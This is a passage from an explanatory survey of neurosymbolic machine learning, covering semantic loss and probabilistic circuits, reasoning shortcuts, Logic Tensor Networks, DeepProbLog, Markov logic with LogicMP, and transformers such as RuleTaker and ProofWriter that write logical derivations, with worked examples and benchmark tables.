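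3. If the light is green and the road is clear, the rule holds only if the car moves. Given a green light, this case has probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.

Z is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.24) = 0.496, the same as before. The sums are correct because no two cases can be true together, a property called determinism. The products are correct because the parts they join share no statement, a property called decomposability. The formula ¬G ∨ ¬C ∨ F lacks determinism. Adding its three probabilities gives 0.6 because some combinations are counted more than once, such as those in which the light is red and the road is blocked.

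Off-the-shelf compilers can turn a formula into such a circuit. Each rule needs compiling only once, and the same circuit works for every image. A forward pass through the circuit computes Z, and a backward pass computes how Z changes with each probability, which backpropagation needs. Both passes take time proportional to the size of the circuit. For the rule "exactly one of n classes", Xu and colleagues note that using a circuit reduces the number of steps from about n² to about n.

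In the worst case, though, the circuit grows exponentially with the length of the rule. Computing Z is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the assignments that make an arbitrary propositional formula true. All these methods also need propositional rules, so a rule about every car on the road must first be grounded, or written out for each car, which makes the formula longer.

### How the output layer compares with the penalty

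Ahmed and colleagues (2022) repeated the path and sushi tasks and added a harder one based on maps from the video game Warcraft II. A network is given a picture of a map and must mark the route with the lowest total weight from the top left to the bottom right of a 12-by-12 grid, where water, for example, has a higher weight than earth. The table gives the percentage of outputs that obeyed the rule and, in brackets, the percentage that were exactly correct.

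| Task | Ordinary network | Penalty | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid paths | 7.0 (5.6) | 75.2 (28.5) | 100 (37.6) |
| Sushi rankings | 2.7 (1.0) | 69.8 (15.0) | 100 (20.8) |
| Warcraft routes | 56.9 (55.0) | 61.2 (59.4) | 100 (78.2) |

The 75.2% figure for the penalty on grid paths is probably a mistake. The original paper and Ahmed and colleagues (2024) both give 69.9%, and the 2024 paper lists 75.2% for a variant that also penalises indecision. The best such variant penalises indecision only among the outputs that obey the rule. It reached 91.6% on grid paths and 96.0% on sushi rankings, so a penalty can come close to a hard rule on some tasks, though it does not guarantee that outputs obey the rule.

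The output layer's higher accuracy comes partly from its guarantee and partly from its ability to represent dependence between outputs, which the penalised network lacks. A comparison on twelve collections of hierarchical data separates these two effects better, because both methods in it always obeyed the rules. The semantic probabilistic layer beat the method of Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz on eleven of the twelve and did about equally well on the other. On images of microscopic algae, it got all the labels right for 58.7% of the items, compared with 48.2% for the other method. But on nine of the collections, including all eight that concerned the functions of genes, neither method got all the labels right for more than about 8% of the items, even though every answer obeyed the rules.

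### Splitting rules that are too large

There are about 6.67 × 10^21 valid Sudoku grids, and even a circuit that reuses repeated parts of the calculation becomes too large. *Semantic Strengthening of Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2023) splits the rule into smaller ones, one for each row, column and 3-by-3 box, and treats them as independent. Z is then approximately the product of their probabilities. The smaller rules can conflict where they overlap. The row rule may push a cell towards 4 while the column rule pushes it towards 2, because neither calculation takes the other into account.

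The method therefore pauses training at intervals and measures, for each pair of rules that share a cell, how much knowing that one holds reveals about the other. It joins the most dependent pairs into single rules, compiles new circuits and resumes training, until it reaches a limit on computing time. On Sudoku puzzles with ten empty cells, an ordinary network solved 16.8%, a network trained with fully split rules solved 22.1%, and one trained with the most dependent rules joined solved 28.0%. On the Warcraft maps, the corresponding shares of valid routes were 56.9%, 63.2% and 72.7%. More than a quarter of the routes were invalid even with the best version, because the rules are still training penalties and do not guarantee valid routes.

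### Output that appears one word at a time

The calculations above work because the network produces all its probabilities at once. A language model produces one word at a time, and the probability of each word depends on the words before it, so even a very simple rule becomes hard to evaluate. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the exact probability that the third word is "green" is a sum over 2.5 billion pairs of first and second words, and each further position multiplies the number of terms by 50,000.

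*A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2023) estimates Z close to one example instead of over all possible outputs. The network first generates a complete output. The program then tries every alternative at each position in turn, keeping the rest fixed, and computes the probability the network assigns to each. It treats these probabilities as independent and feeds them into the circuit. The penalty therefore measures how likely the rule is to hold among outputs similar to the generated one, but gives little information about very different outputs.

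On the same kind of Sudoku puzzles, a network that filled in the cells one by one solved 22.4% without the penalty and 28.2% with it. On the Warcraft maps, the penalty raised the share of valid routes from 76.6% to 79.0%. Generating the route step by step made a bigger difference, since a network that produced the whole route at once reached only 61.2%, even when trained with the exact penalty.

Ahmed and colleagues also trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to avoid a list of swear words and slurs, and used an automatic tool to judge whether its text was toxic. The original model produced at least one toxic text in 25 attempts for 34.1% of prompts. Further training on its own non-toxic text lowered this to 14.1%, and the penalty lowered it to 9.8%. A hard ban, which set the probability of every listed word to zero in the original model, lowered it only to 27.9%, since the model could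 still write toxic text without using those words.

### Reasoning shortcuts

A network can also satisfy a correct rule while misidentifying every symbol in it. This often happens when the training labels cover only the rule's conclusion. *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers* (Bembenek and Murray, 2024) gives the example of a network that identifies two handwritten bits, a and b, and passes them to a fixed program that computes a xor b, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they are the same. The training examples are labeled with the xor but not with the bits.

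A network might read every handwritten 0 as a 1 and every handwritten 1 as a 0. Swapping both bits does not change whether they differ, so the answer is always right even though every symbol is wrong. Z is 1 and the semantic loss is 0, so neither the penalty nor a hard layer corrects the error. More examples of the same kind do not help, because the correct and swapped readings both fit all of them. Researchers call such a solution a reasoning shortcut.

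The error appears when someone uses the symbols for another purpose. If an engineer replaces "xor" with "and", the swapped network gives the wrong answer for two 0s and for two 1s. Xin Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, describes a more serious case from a driving benchmark. A network can correctly predict that a car should stop while confusing pedestrians with red lights, since both are reasons to stop. If engineers then added a rule that lets ambulances pass red lights, an ambulance might drive towards pedestrians.

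Whether a shortcut exists depends on the rule, the training examples and the design of the network. Suppose a network learns digits from labels that give only the sum of two of them. If the examples include 0 + 0 = 0, the network must read 0 as 0, and examples that pair 0 with each of the other digits then determine how it must read those. But in the MNIST-Half benchmark, the sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. A network can read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, and still get 5 and 6 for the last two sums.

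The design of the network can matter as much. Marconato, Teso and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, considered the xor of three bits. Four of the eight possible inputs have the answer 0 and four have the answer 1. A network that looks at all three bits together can map each input to any of the four that share its answer. There are 4^4 = 256 ways to do this for each answer and 256 × 256 = 65,536 in all, only one of which identifies the bits correctly. A network that applies the same function to each bit separately has no shortcut. Swapping 0 and 1 in all three bits would reverse the answer, so the training labels rule it out. This works only when the number of bits is odd, so it fails for Bembenek and Murray's pair.

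### Finding shortcuts before training

Bembenek and Murray proved that for some rules, no amount of training on the final answers alone can ensure correct symbols. But a designer can check in advance whether a particular rule has this problem. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) give a solver the rules and the intended meaning of each symbol, and use it to search for any other assignment of meanings that satisfies the rules. Any such assignment is a shortcut. If the solver proves that none exists, the rules determine the symbols. Deciding whether they do is co-NP-complete, like propositional entailment, and a shortcut is a short certificate that they don't.

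All eight benchmark tasks tested had shortcuts when different inputs could share a symbol. Xor had one, MNIST-Half had two, and a task with even and odd digits had 35. For two driving tasks and two tasks about coloured shapes, the solver reached its limit of 10,000 shortcuts in about half a second. Requiring the network to use every symbol exactly once removed all the shortcuts in two of the eight tasks. The counts for the driving and shape tasks come from only two to eight artificial examples each, so the full training data might rule out many of those shortcuts.

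Trained networks may use far fewer shortcuts than a solver finds, though the result below comes from small tasks with clear images. Xu trained networks on arithmetic with handwritten digits and looked for correct answers reached from misread digits. All 94 cases involved a product of zero. When one digit is 0, a network can mistake the other, such as a 5 for a 7, without changing the answer. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of zero, every shortcut involved 7 instead. The networks could also have mixed up digits for twelve other answers, but they never did.

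Xu also corrected part of the earlier analysis. Takemura and colleagues had grouped shortcuts that differ only by a relabelling of the symbols, such as swapping 0 and 1 everywhere. Their definition applies one relabelling to the whole problem, but a task with objects of different colours, shapes and sizes takes its symbols from separate sets. On one such task, with the sets padded to the same size, a single relabelling left 90.9% of the pairs of solutions looking unrelated. Relabelling each set separately showed that every pair was related. The grouping matters because a single label can often rule out a whole group of related shortcuts.

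### Remedies

Labelling some of the symbols is the most direct remedy. One labelled bit is enough for the xor network, because it shows which of the two readings is right. Takemura and colleagues automated this with a program that finds a shortcut, adds the correct label for one symbol the shortcut gets wrong, and repeats until no shortcuts remain. Three of the digit tasks needed one label and the fourth needed two. One of the driving tasks needed 21, one for every output, so the rule had contributed almost nothing to identifying the symbols. On the other driving task, neither this method nor choosing labels at random removed all the shortcuts within 100 rounds.

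Other remedies need no extra labels but cover fewer cases. One is to require that a second network can reconstruct the input from the symbols, which prevents the first network from giving two different inputs the same symbols. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023), also by Marconato and colleagues, calculates that this reduces the number of solutions for the xor of three bits from 65,536 to 576. The network they trained this way still learned a shortcut. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) encode the rules and constraints in a single matrix that training can use directly. They found that how the network connects to the logic strongly affects whether shortcuts appear.

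The independence assumption behind semantic loss prevents a network that cannot avoid a shortcut from showing that its symbols are uncertain. If the xor of two bits is 1, the possible readings are (0, 1) and (1, 0), and a network with no further information should give each a probability of one half. But independent probabilities of one half for each bit would give all four combinations a quarter each, so Z would be only 0.5. The loss reaches 0 only if the network gives one of the two readings a probability of 1, and that reading may be wrong. Takemura and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by van Krieken and others that establishes this limitation more generally. The semantic probabilistic layer allows a mixture of two independent sets of probabilities, which can represent both readings equally and still obey the rule. The remaining uncertainty then shows a designer which symbols to label.

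## First-order rules and the cost of spelling them out, from 2016

Semantic loss and the output layers that followed it accept only propositional rules, so designers have to ground any other rule first. Starting in 2016, researchers built systems that accept first-order formulas directly. Most of these systems still ground the formulas internally, and others replace "for all" with an average over a sample of objects, though researchers often describe them as supporting first-order logic.

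### How many instances a rule has

The number of instances of a rule depends on how many variables it has. Among 1,000 people, "every smoker coughs" has 1,000 instances. "Friends of smokers smoke", or ∀x ∀y ((Smokes(x) ∧ Friends(x, y)) → Smokes(y)), has one for every ordered pair of people, or a million. A rule with three variables has a billion.

How the instances overlap matters even more. The instances of "every smoker coughs" have no statement in common, so if the network's outputs are independent, the rule probability Z is a product of 1,000 simple terms. Other rules tie all their instances together. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LogicMP*, a different group from the one behind semantic loss, worked with scanned forms. Their network decides, for each pair of tokens (words or pieces of words), whether the two belong to the same block of text. If a and b share a block, and b and c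 do, then a and c must as well:

∀a ∀b ∀c ((Same(a, b) ∧ Same(b, c)) → Same(a, c))

A form with 512 tokens has 512² (about 262,000) Same(a, b) statements and 512³ (about 134 million) instances of the rule. When the researchers tried to compile the rule into a circuit, the compiler failed on any text longer than eight tokens. A better compiler would probably not help much, because computing Z exactly for rules like this one is #P-complete.

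Some programs avoid grounding by treating similar objects as a group. If every person had the same probability of smoking, a program could count how many people smoke without tracking which ones. But a network that estimates this probability from a photograph of each person gives each a different value, so the people are no longer interchangeable.

Function symbols can make the number of instances infinite. Suppose motherOf(x) names the mother of x. Starting from one dog, rex, a program can write motherOf(rex), motherOf(motherOf(rex)) and so on without end, and the rule ∀x (Dog(x) → Dog(motherOf(x))) has an instance for each of these names, including rex. A system with function symbols must therefore generate only the instances needed to answer a particular question, or restrict the functions to values on a fixed list.

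### "For all" as an average

In *Logic Tensor Networks* (2016), Luciano Serafini and Artur d'Avila Garcez represent each object as a list of numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph, and each predicate as a network that takes those numbers and returns a truth value between 0 and 1. A function symbol such as motherOf becomes a numerical function from one list to another. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues gave a fuller account in a 2020 paper with the same main title.

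The system accepts any first-order formula, but its quantifiers do not range over a whole domain. A variable stands for a finite list of examples, and the truth value of "for all" is a kind of average over the truth values u₁, ..., uₙ of the instances:

for all: 1 − ((1/n) Σ (1 − uᵢ)^p)^(1/p)

The designer chooses p, which must be at least 1. Suppose the network assigns "is an animal" a truth value of 1 for 99 of 100 dogs and 0 for the last. In first-order logic, "every dog is an animal" is false of this list. The formula gives 0.99 when p is 1, 0.90 when p is 2 and 0.54 when p is 6, and it approaches 0 only as p grows without limit. The value also depends on the length of the list. With one exception among 10,000 dogs and p equal to 2, it is 0.99.

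The average can therefore be high even if the rule fails for some dog. Suppose the rule holds for each of 1,000 dogs with an independent probability of 0.999. The average is 0.999, but the probability that the rule holds for all of them is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. During training, the average covers only the current batch, so a dog outside the batch has no effect on that step.

Objects to which a rule does not apply can also raise the average. "If x is a dog, then x is an animal" counts as true of every teapot, so the average over 990 teapots and 10 dogs is at least 0.99 even if the network classifies none of the dogs as animals. Badreddine and colleagues therefore added guarded quantifiers, which average only over the objects that meet a condition. The ordinary and guarded forms are equivalent in classical logic, but in one of their examples, with three objects, the ordinary form gives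 0.83 and the guarded form gives 0.75.

Training adjusts the networks to raise the combined truth value of all the formulas, including the labelled examples, which the designer writes as facts. The rules are therefore soft, and the system can work with information that contradicts itself. In one test, the researchers supplied facts about 14 people together with rules such as "smoking causes cancer" and "friends of smokers smoke". Two of the people smoked and did not have cancer, so the facts and rules could not all be true, and a classical prover could have derived anything from them. Training produced a compromise that slightly altered some of the facts and only partly satisfied the rule about friends.

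*Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) still applies the same averages to records of business processes, such as loan applications.

### One rule under four connectives

The designer must also choose a formula for each connective, and the choice affects what the network learns. For example, the Rex network gives "Rex is a dog" a value a of 0.9 and "Rex is an animal" a value c of 0.3. The table shows four common versions of "if dog, then animal". The last two columns give the slopes that training follows, meaning how fast the truth value rises or falls as each input increases.

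| Version of "if ... then" | Formula | Truth value | Slope for "animal" | Slope for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| Goguen | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c/a | 0.33 | 1.11 | −0.37 |
| Reichenbach | 1 − a + ac | 0.37 | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 − a + c, but at most 1 | 0.40 | 1 | −1 |

The truth values are close but have different slopes. With the Gödel version, training raises "animal" but never lowers "dog", even if the network has mistaken a teapot for a dog. The Gödel truth value can also jump. If "dog" and "animal" are both 0.30, the rule is completely true, but raising "dog" to 0.31 drops the rule's truth value to 0.30. The Łukasiewicz value drops only to 0.99.

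The Goguen slope for "animal" is 1/a, so among objects that break the rule, the push is strongest for those least likely to be dogs. The Reichenbach slope is a, which makes the push strongest where the rule most clearly applies. If the two statements are independent, the Reichenbach value also equals the probability that the rule holds.

Emile van Krieken, Erman Acar and Frank van Harmelen analysed these slopes in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020) and found that the Gödel version performs poorly in practice. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020), by the same researchers, extends the analysis to the other connectives and the quantifiers. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) concludes that the Goguen version is also unsuitable for gradient-based training.

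Badreddine and colleagues use the Reichenbach version, with multiplication for "and". One remaining problem is that the slope of the "for all" formula can grow without limit as every instance approaches complete truth. They prevent this by moving all values slightly away from 0 or 1 before applying the formulas.

### A conclusion that does not follow

Training a system to satisfy formulas does not show what the formulas entail. Badreddine and colleagues demonstrate this with "A or B", which does not entail A because B alone could be true. They gave A and B adjustable truth values that started at 0 and trained the system to make "A or B" true, using the formula a + b − ab. Because the two values started equal, the formula had the same slope in each, and they rose together until both reached 1. A was true in all ten training runs. Anyone who checked A after training would wrongly conclude that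 "A or B" entails it.

They then changed the objective so that the program searched for values that make "A or B" true and A false. It found the counterexample A = 0, B = 1. A solver tests entailment in a similar way, but this program searches by small adjustments and can miss a counterexample that exists. If the search fails, the researchers assume that the conclusion follows, although the failure is only evidence and doesn't prove it.

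### Networks that supply facts to a logic program

DeepProbLog, which researchers at KU Leuven and other universities introduced in 2018, uses probabilities instead of degrees of truth. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) describes it in detail. It extends ProbLog, a logic programming language in which each basic fact can have a probability. Suppose a burglary has probability 0.1 and an earthquake 0.2, and either one sets off an alarm. If the alarm sounds, Mary hears it with probability 0.5, and she phones if she hears it. If the basic facts are independent, the probability that she phones is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or 0.14.

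In DeepProbLog, a network can supply the probabilities. The standard example has two images of handwritten digits and a label that gives only their sum. A network reads each image and gives a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. The program contains one rule: the sum of images X and Y is Z if X shows the digit A, Y shows the digit B, and Z is A + B. For the query "do these images sum to 8?", the system works as follows:

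1. It grounds the rule, keeping only the instances that can prove the query. Nine pairs of digits sum to 8: 0 and 8, 1 and 7, and so on up to 8 and 0.
2. It turns these instances into a propositional formula and compiles the formula into a circuit.
3. It runs the network on both images and puts the probabilities into the circuit.

If p(k) and q(k) are the probabilities that the first and second images show the digit k, the result is:

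P(sum is 8) = p(0)q(8) + p(1)q(7) + ... + p(8)q(0)

Suppose the network assigns the first image a probability of 0.7 of being a 3, 0.2 of being a 5 and 0.1 of being an 8. It assigns the second a probability of 0.6 of being a 5, 0.3 of being a 3 and 0.1 of being a 6. Only two of the nine terms are above zero, and the total is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.48. The slope for "the first image is a 3" is q(5), or 0.6, and the slope for "the first image is a 5" is q(3), or 0.3. Training on the label 8 therefore pushes the first reading towards 3 twice as hard as towards 5, although nobody has labelled either image.

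The rule is hard, since every combination of digits and sum that the system considers obeys it. A user can still get inconsistent answers by asking about each digit and the sum separately. Suppose the network gives both images probabilities of 0.4 for 0, 0.3 for 1 and 0.3 for 2. The most likely digit in each image is 0, but the most likely sum is 2, which has a probability of 0.33, compared with 0.16 for a sum of 0.

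### What the rules added

The table shows the percentage of correct sums on new images. The ordinary network, which Manhaeve and colleagues trained for comparison, predicts the sum directly from the images. The figures for Logic Tensor Networks come from Badreddine and colleagues.

| System | One digit each, 30,000 examples | One digit each, 3,000 | Two digits each, 15,000 | Two digits each, 1,500 |
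|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 93.5 | 78.3 | 60.9 | 1.3 |
| DeepProbLog | 97.2 | 92.2 | 95.2 | 87.2 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 98.0 | 93.5 | 95.4 | 88.2 |

The rules helped most when examples were scarce, because the ordinary network had to learn addition as well as how to read digits. The small lead of Logic Tensor Networks over DeepProbLog means little, because Badreddine and colleagues averaged the ten best of fifteen runs for Logic Tensor Networks and the ordinary network but took the DeepProbLog figures from the DeepProbLog paper. They selected runs this way because training for Logic Tensor Networks got stuck at the start in about one run in five.

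A first-order rule can also apply to inputs larger than any in training. Manhaeve and colleagues took the network that had learned from single digits, connected it to a rule for adding two-digit numbers, and got 93.4% of the sums right without further training. In another test, they wrote a program that sorts a list by comparing neighbouring numbers, and trained a network to decide when to swap them. After training on lists of only two numbers, the system sorted lists of 64 numbers perfectly. An earlier system, ∂4, which also filled gaps in programs, sorted lists of 64 perfectly after training on lists of two or three numbers, but its accuracy fell to 20.7% when the training lists had four.

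Rules do not ensure that the network learns the intended symbols. When all three numbers in a sum were images, the network learned another reasoning shortcut, reading every digit as 0 because 0 + 0 = 0 is a valid sum. A penalty for giving the same answer to everything fixed this only when it was heavy enough. In a task where each picture showed two coins and was labelled only by whether they matched, 56% of runs found no solution and 33% found an unintended one. With ten fully labelled examples, 92% found the intended solution.

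Exact calculation also takes time. For single-digit addition, grounding and compiling took 0.01 seconds per example, and running the network and the circuit took 0.002 seconds. For a simplified poker game, the largest program in the tests, these steps took 1.3 and 0.05 seconds. DeepProbLog stores each circuit and reuses it, so single-digit addition needs only 19 circuits, one for each possible sum.

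DeepProbLog covers logic programs, in which each rule has one conclusion and a list of conditions. (Logicians call such rules Horn rules if none of the conditions is negated.) A user cannot state that Rex is a dog or a wolf without specifying how the choice comes about, and the system treats whatever it cannot derive as false. Badreddine and colleagues describe DeepProbLog as free of function symbols, but this seems to be a mistake, because Manhaeve and colleagues' definition allows them and the program for longer numbers uses them to build lists of images. That program handles a list of any length because each step leaves a shorter list. A rule such as "x is a dog if motherOf(x) is a dog" has no such end point, so a search for instances may never stop.

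### Markov logic and LogicMP

In 2006, Matthew Richardson and Pedro Domingos introduced Markov logic, which gives each first-order rule a weight w. A possible state of the world becomes less likely by a factor of e^w for every instance of the rule that it breaks. A rule with weight 0 has no effect, and a rule approaches a hard constraint as its weight grows without limit. In its usual form, Markov logic assumes a finite list of objects, each with one name.

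In one instance of the rule for scanned forms, the network gives Same(a, b) and Same(b, c) probabilities of 0.9 each, but Same(a, c) only 0.3. The rule is broken when the first two are true and the third is false, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.567 if the three are independent. With a weight of 2, Markov logic divides this by e², or about 7.4, and rescales the probabilities of all eight true/false combinations to add up to 1. The probability of breaking the rule falls to 0.15, and the three statements now have probabilities of 0.80, 0.80 and 0.59.

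The exact calculation is impossible for 262,000 linked statements. Xu, Wang and colleagues use an approximation called mean field, which keeps a separate probability for each statement and updates them all repeatedly. For Same(a, c), the program multiplies the probabilities of the two conditions to get 0.81, then multiplies this by the weight to get 1.62. It then multiplies the odds of Same(a, c), which were 0.3 to 0.7, by e^1.62, giving a new probability of 0.68. The same instance also lowers the probabilities of the other two statements to 0.72, because a and b cannot share a block if b and c do and a and c do not. After repeated updates, the probabilities settle at about 0.83, 0.83 and 0.63, which is close to the exact answer but a little too high.

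Same(a, c) receives a contribution from every possible b. Xu, Wang and colleagues observed that adding up these contributions for all pairs at once is a matrix multiplication, which graphics chips do very quickly. Their LogicMP layer takes all 134 million instances into account without writing out each one, and it handled the 512-token forms in 0.03 seconds.

LogicMP's gain in accuracy was smaller than its gain in speed. On the forms, it raised the F1 score from 82.0 to 83.3 overall, and from 46.7 to 50.1 for blocks of more than 20 tokens, where distant pairs matter most. A version of semantic loss that penalised each instance separately reached 82.0 overall and 47.8 on the long blocks. For the task of finding names in news text, one rule was that items in the same list usually belong to the same category, so if "Barcelona" appears next to "Juventus", both are probably football clubs. For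 texts with lists, LogicMP raised F1 from 94.7 to 97.4.

It made a larger difference on Cora, a collection of academic citations in which the task is to find duplicate entries. The rules for Cora have more than 300 billion instances. LogicMP scored 0.82 on the area under the precision-recall curve, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when a system ranks correct facts above incorrect ones. An earlier method that trained the same network on far fewer instances scored 0.64. Xu, Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the additional training that LogicMP's speed allowed.

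Even so, some of LogicMP's final answers may break a rule, because the weights make the rules soft and the updates are approximate.

### What each system covers

The table lists the formulas each system accepts and what the system computes. It includes the semantic probabilistic layer from the previous section for comparison.

| System | Formulas | Functions and equality | Rules | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
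| Semantic probabilistic layer | Propositional, so a designer must ground other rules first | Neither | Hard | Exact |
| Logic Tensor Networks | Any first-order formula, over a finite sample | Both, with equality as a degree of similarity | Soft | Average over the sample; entailment by search |
| DeepProbLog | Logic programs | Functions, including ones that build lists; different names mean different objects | Hard | Exact |
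| Scallop | Datalog programs with recursion, negation and totals | Arithmetic; different names mean different objects | Hard | Exact, or limited to the most likely proofs |
| Markov logic | First-order formulas over a finite list of objects | Function values known in advance; different names mean different objects | Soft, or hard with infinite weight | Usually approximate |
| LogicMP | "For all" rules over a finite list of objects | Same limits as Markov logic | Soft | Approximate |

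Scallop uses a version of Datalog, a logic language for databases. Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, compared it with DeepProbLog and DomiKnowS. They explain that DeepProbLog considers every proof of a query, while Scallop can keep only the most likely few, which makes it faster. In the digit example, keeping one proof would give the sum of 8 a probability of 0.42 instead of 0.48. The error can be much greater if the system discards many unlikely proofs whose probabilities add up to a large total.

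DomiKnowS accepts constraints that look like first-order formulas, but Sinha and colleagues note that it does not follow the semantics of any established logic. This lets users choose among several training methods. At prediction time, they can also run an optimisation program that selects the best combination of answers satisfying the constraints, so the rules are soft during training and hard at prediction. DomiKnowS also lets a designer label any intermediate symbol, which can help prevent shortcuts.

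De Smet and De Raedt classify only four of the 26 systems in their table as using full first-order logic. Ten use logic programs or an extension of them. Even the classification of those four is open to dispute. Badreddine and colleagues argue that one of them, Deep Logic Models, handles only the connectives. Two others of the four, including Logic Tensor Networks, use fuzzy truth values.

The DeepLog system of Derkinderen and colleagues makes these differences easier to examine because it separates the formula from the method of calculation. It takes first-order formulas that a program has already grounded, and its designers observe that nearly all neurosymbolic systems define the meaning of their logic in propositional terms. A user can evaluate the same formula under different logics. If a network gives a burglary 0.6 and an earthquake 0.5, the value of "burglary or earthquake" is 0.8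 as a probability, 0.6 in Gödel logic and 1 in Łukasiewicz logic. DeepLog turns each choice into a circuit that runs on graphics chips, so researchers can compare logics without changing the surrounding software.

### What a finite list of objects leaves open

Most systems that enforce first-order rules exactly do so only for a fixed list of objects. The guarantee can still be strong. DeepProbLog, for example, grounds its rules again for each new query, so they hold for images the network has never seen. But rules over a fixed list differ from first-order logic in several ways.

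A system that checks only a list of objects can accept conclusions that do not follow in first-order logic. If the list contains three dogs and the system knows that each is an animal, then "every dog is an animal" is true of the list, and the system will wrongly answer that it follows. In first-order logic it does not follow from those facts, because there may be a fourth dog that is not on the list.

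A finite list can also make consistent rules contradict each other. Consider three rules: every number has a number larger than it; if x is larger than y and y is larger than z, then x is larger than z; and no number is larger than itself. All three are true of the whole numbers, but on a list from 0 to 999, the first rule fails at 999. No nonempty finite list can satisfy all three, because a chain of ever larger numbers must eventually repeat a number, and the second rule then makes that number larger than itself. A system that grounds these rules on such a list will therefore find a contradiction, even though the rules are consistent in first-order logic.

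Longer lists don't remove these problems, and the number of instances grows quickly with the length of the list. Ordinary language makes this worse, because a text can mention people and things that no designer listed in advance. A derivation doesn't need the list. The four-line derivation that Rex is an animal uses the rule about dogs once, for Rex, and remains valid however many other dogs there are.

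## Language models that write derivations, from 2020

Because derivations need no fixed list of objects, they suit ordinary text. From 2020, researchers trained language models to answer questions using rules written in English, and then to write out the derivations. The models are transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Training makes them likely to write valid steps but does not rule out invalid ones. A separate program can rule those out by checking each step, provided that the steps are formulas.

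### Answering from rules in English

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, trained a transformer to decide whether a statement follows from a short text. They named it RuleTaker. A program generates each training text in three steps:

1. It picks up to 16 facts and up to 9 rules at random, written as a logic program.
2. It derives everything that follows from them and picks some questions.
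3. It uses templates to turn the facts, rules and questions into English.

One text includes the facts "Bob is big" and "Bob is round" and the rules "Big people are rough" and "All rough people are green". The question is whether Bob is green. The answer is "true", because Bob is big and therefore rough, and rough people are green. This question has depth 2 because the derivation uses two rules. A question has depth 0 if the text states the fact directly. As in most logic programming, any statement that does not follow from the text counts as false.

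Clark and colleagues trained five models, each on questions up to a different depth, and tested all of them on questions up to depth 5. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Depth of question | Trained on depth 0 | Trained up to 1 | Trained up to 2 | Trained up to 3 | Trained up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 57.9 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
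| 2 | 34.3 | 36.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 23.1 | 71.1 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 43.4 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 12.3 | 37.2 | 97.6 | 99.8 |

Some of these models scored well below the 50% expected from chance. A model trained only on depth-0 questions probably learns to reject every statement that the text does not list. If the rules imply that Bob is green, it then wrongly rejects "Bob is green" and accepts "Bob is not green". But the model trained on questions up to depth 3 scored 97.6% at depth 5, which suggested that it had learned a general procedure for applying rules.

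Wording affected the scores more than depth did. The models scored above 90% on five of six sets of questions about hand-written rules. On texts that crowd workers had reworded, a model scored 98% if its training included such texts and 66% if it did not. Clark and colleagues showed that the network's answers usually matched those of a formal reasoner, but left open whether it was really reasoning.

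### Writing the steps

RuleTaker gives an answer without a derivation. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, trained a larger transformer to write both. In one of their examples, the text describes several people and the question is whether Charlie is quiet. With the notation simplified, ProofWriter's derivation is:

1. Charlie is blue, a fact.
2. Charlie is kind, from line 1 and the rule that blue people are kind.
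3. Charlie is young, from line 2 and the rule that kind people are young.
4. Charlie is big, a fact.
5. Charlie is quiet, from lines 3 and 4 and the rule that people who are big and young are quiet.

Lines 2, 3 and 5 each combine two steps of the Rex derivation. They apply a rule about everyone to Charlie and then use modus ponens.

Tafjord and colleagues built two versions. One writes the answer and the whole derivation in a single pass. The other writes one new conclusion at a time, adds it to the text, and repeats with the longer text until it can conclude nothing more. It then looks for the question among its conclusions. Both versions were trained on questions or texts up to depth 3. The table gives the percentages of correct answers and correct derivations on new questions.

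| Depth | Single pass: answers | Single pass: derivations | One step at a time: answers | One step at a time: derivations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 95.4 |
| 2 | 99.4 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 91.7 |
| 3 | 99.2 | 93.4 | 99.7 | 90.4 |
| 4 | 95.4 | 69.9 | 99.7 | 88.9 |
| 5 | 72.9 | 27.4 | 98.9 | 87.8 |

At depth 5, the single-pass version answered 72.9% of the questions correctly but wrote a correct derivation for only 27.4%, so on at least 45% of the questions it gave the right answer without a correct derivation. The step-by-step version did much better because each step uses only one rule, so a five-step derivation consists of five tasks like those in its training.

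Working one step at a time has drawbacks. The model derives everything it can before it processes the question, and each conclusion lengthens a text that must fit within the network's input limit. To answer "no", it must first have found every conclusion that does follow. It found exactly the right set of conclusions for 93.9% of texts with derivations up to depth 5 and beyond, compared with 44.6% for a single-pass version.

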